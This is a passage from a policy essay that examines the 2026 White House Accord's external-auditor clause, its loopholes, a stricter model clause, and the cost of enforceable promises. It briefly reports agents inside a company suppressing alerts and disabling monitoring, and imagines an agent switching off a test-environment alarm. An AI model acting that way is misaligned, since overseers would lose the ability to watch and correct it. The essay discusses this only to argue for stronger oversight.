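Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to letting the regulated companies do so. She suggests copying financial accounting, where a non-profit with technical expertise, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. Under their plan, the government would define the outcomes it wanted and license private bodies to work out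 how to achieve them. No such system exists yet, and the licensed bodies would need protection from the companies that paid them.

Ball's argument is strongest for capability thresholds and weakest for procedural requirements. Legislators don't need to know how to measure a model's skill in biology to require that a company name its auditor, publish the findings or announce a change in advance. These requirements will probably remain useful, since accountants and other auditors have worked under similar ones for decades. A law could set these requirements and leave the technical tests to specialists.

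Congress could also override state laws on AI, as the White House recommended in March 2026. The White House did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, so an override would make the wording of developers' own commitments matter even more.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent recent pledge is very loosely worded. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee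 the results.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty and no penalty. A legal analysis published by Mondaq described the promise of an outside auditor as the Accord's most interesting feature. The clause, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended".

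The companies accepted some deadlines when they met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), they agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January to review their compliance, so a company that tried and failed to arrange a meeting would not have broken its commitment.

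The dates are an improvement because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They settle little else, as the five questions from the start show:

| Question | What the auditor clause provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The six signatories | Which of their models count as "frontier" |
| What triggers the duty? | Nothing specific; it is a general duty | Whether an audit must come before a release or a large training run |
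| What must the company do? | Have an auditor assess whether its controls operate "as intended" | Which controls, how the auditor tests them and what it may see |
| By when? | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | When the first assessment ends and how often to repeat it |
| Who judges? | The auditor reports to a board committee | Who qualifies as independent, and whether anyone outside sees the report |

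The phrase "as intended" is the biggest problem. An auditor applying it would check whether a control does what the company meant it to do, not whether it makes the model safe, so a weak control that works as designed would pass.

A company could therefore comply in form only. Suppose a developer signs a contract on 30 December with a consulting firm that already sells it other services. The developer asks the firm to check only one control, an alarm that should alert an engineer if an agent tries to reach the internet from a test environment. The firm triggers the alarm, confirms that an engineer gets the alert and reports that the control is operating as intended. Only the board committee ever sees the report, which it reads in January.

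The developer has now done everything the clause requires, but the auditor never tested whether an agent could switch the alarm off first. This is a realistic danger. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

The signatories may do much better than this. OpenAI describes the assessments it announced in November as part of its work on the Accord, and they go well beyond testing one alarm. Anthropic had given METR close to employee-level access even before the companies accepted the December dates. But the Accord doesn't require any of this, so a company that offered far less could claim to have kept the same promise.

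### A stricter auditor clause

The clause would be harder to escape if it named the auditor, defined its terms, made the findings public and required notice before any change. A version for one company might read as follows, with Example Audit as an invented auditor:

1. **Auditor.** The company appoints Example Audit by 31 December 2026 for two years. Example Audit may not sell the company any other service or own its shares. If the company ends the appointment early, it publishes its reasons and names a replacement within 30 days.
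2. **Terms.** A "covered model" is any model that the company trains with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. To "deploy" a model is to let anyone use it, inside or outside the company, except in an isolated test. A "control" is any safeguard on the company's public list, which states how to test each one and what result counts as a failure.
3. **Assessment.** Example Audit tests every control before the company first deploys a covered model, and again every six months. It also says whether the list leaves out any serious risk. The company gives it the logs, models and staff interviews it needs, and does not deploy the model until it has received the report.
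4. **Publication.** Example Audit publishes its findings within 30 days of delivering the report. The company may remove only details that would expose trade secrets or help an attacker. Example Audit marks each removal and may publicly object to it.
5. **Changes.** The company publishes any change to this clause or to the list of controls, with its reasons, 60 days before the change takes effect. A change that weakens a duty does not apply to models already in training. A change that only adds protection may take effect at once.

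This version makes the usual excuses much harder to use. A company couldn't exempt a model by calling it experimental or a mode of an older model, because the definition depends on computing power. It also couldn't claim that internal use isn't deployment. If an auditor reported that a control had failed, the company could dispute the finding, but readers would see its objection beside the auditor's account.

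The last item deals with rewriting, and it follows the principle in the Gateway case that a company shouldn't apply weaker terms to something it began under stronger ones. The company could still withdraw the whole promise, but it would have to give two months' notice, while staff and customers could still object. Models already in training would stay under the old terms.

The auditor can't veto deployment, so a company could receive a damning report and deploy the model the next day, up to a month before the auditor publishes its findings. A veto would be safer if the auditor had good judgement, but it would give a private firm control over a product worth billions of dollars, and few developers would agree to it. Without a veto, the clause relies on public pressure to make the company act on the report, so it helps only if some audience cares about the result.

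Other weaknesses remain. The company still pays its auditor, which may be reluctant to lose the contract. The limit of 10^26 operations would miss a dangerous model that needed less computing power, and outsiders can't easily check how much a company used. There are no agreed methods for testing some controls, so the auditor would sometimes have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

A California developer could make the clause enforceable by putting it in the framework it publishes under SB 53. The law requires the framework to describe how the company uses outside assessors, and requires the company to follow the framework. If the company then weakened the clause without 60 days' notice, it would breach the framework in force, even though SB 53 doesn't require advance notice. The attorney general could seek a penalty, and a court would decide what the clause meant.

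### The price of stricter terms

Stricter terms make a promise more expensive to keep, and a developer can respond by promising less. This resembles the objection that criticism discourages promises. In the earlier invented example, a company gained $120 million in goodwill from a promise that cost $100 million to keep, so making and keeping the promise was worth $20 million. If audits and delays raise the cost to $130 million, keeping the promise loses the company $10 million. Breaking it would be worse because outsiders can now prove the breach, so the company makes no promise.

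The extra cost might not have this effect if audiences valued a promise more when they could check it. In the example, the goodwill would have to be worth more than $130 million. Business customers that worry about security might value an audited promise that much, but there is little sign yet that ordinary users would.

Some developers have already responded to stricter terms in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote cautious compliance documents for the law and kept their fuller promises elsewhere. Meta refused to sign the EU's code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. These cases suggest that companies pay close attention to which of their words someone could enforce, but they don't show that stricter terms led to worse safety decisions.

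The practical costs can also be large. OpenAI said that stronger security standards for evaluating and training its models had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Fortune (2026). Those costs came from the safeguards rather than an audit, but a strict audit would make them harder to avoid. The fixed costs would burden small developers most, which gives some support to Ferguson's concern about rules that protect large companies from competition. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by exempting developers with revenue below $500 million from its main duties.

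Developers sometimes accept demanding terms. Anthropic's agreement with METR has publication terms much like those of the stricter clause. But Anthropic negotiated them with an organisation it trusted, and it could end the relationship. A company might refuse the same terms if they applied to every future model and a state official could enforce them.

A narrower promise can be more useful than a broad one. If a company will accept strict terms for only three controls, critics can check those three, whereas the Accord's broad clause may give them nothing to check. The company could then advertise its three good results while the serious risks lie elsewhere, as Responsible Care's members could look respectable without reducing their pollution. Requiring the auditor to report what the list leaves out is meant to prevent this, so a reluctant company would most want to remove that requirement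 from the clause.

Legislators could prevent that bargaining by setting the same minimum terms for every large developer. A company couldn't then avoid an audit by promising less than its rivals, and an honest company wouldn't be at a disadvantage for accepting one. The Accord's signatories allowed for this when they agreed that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".
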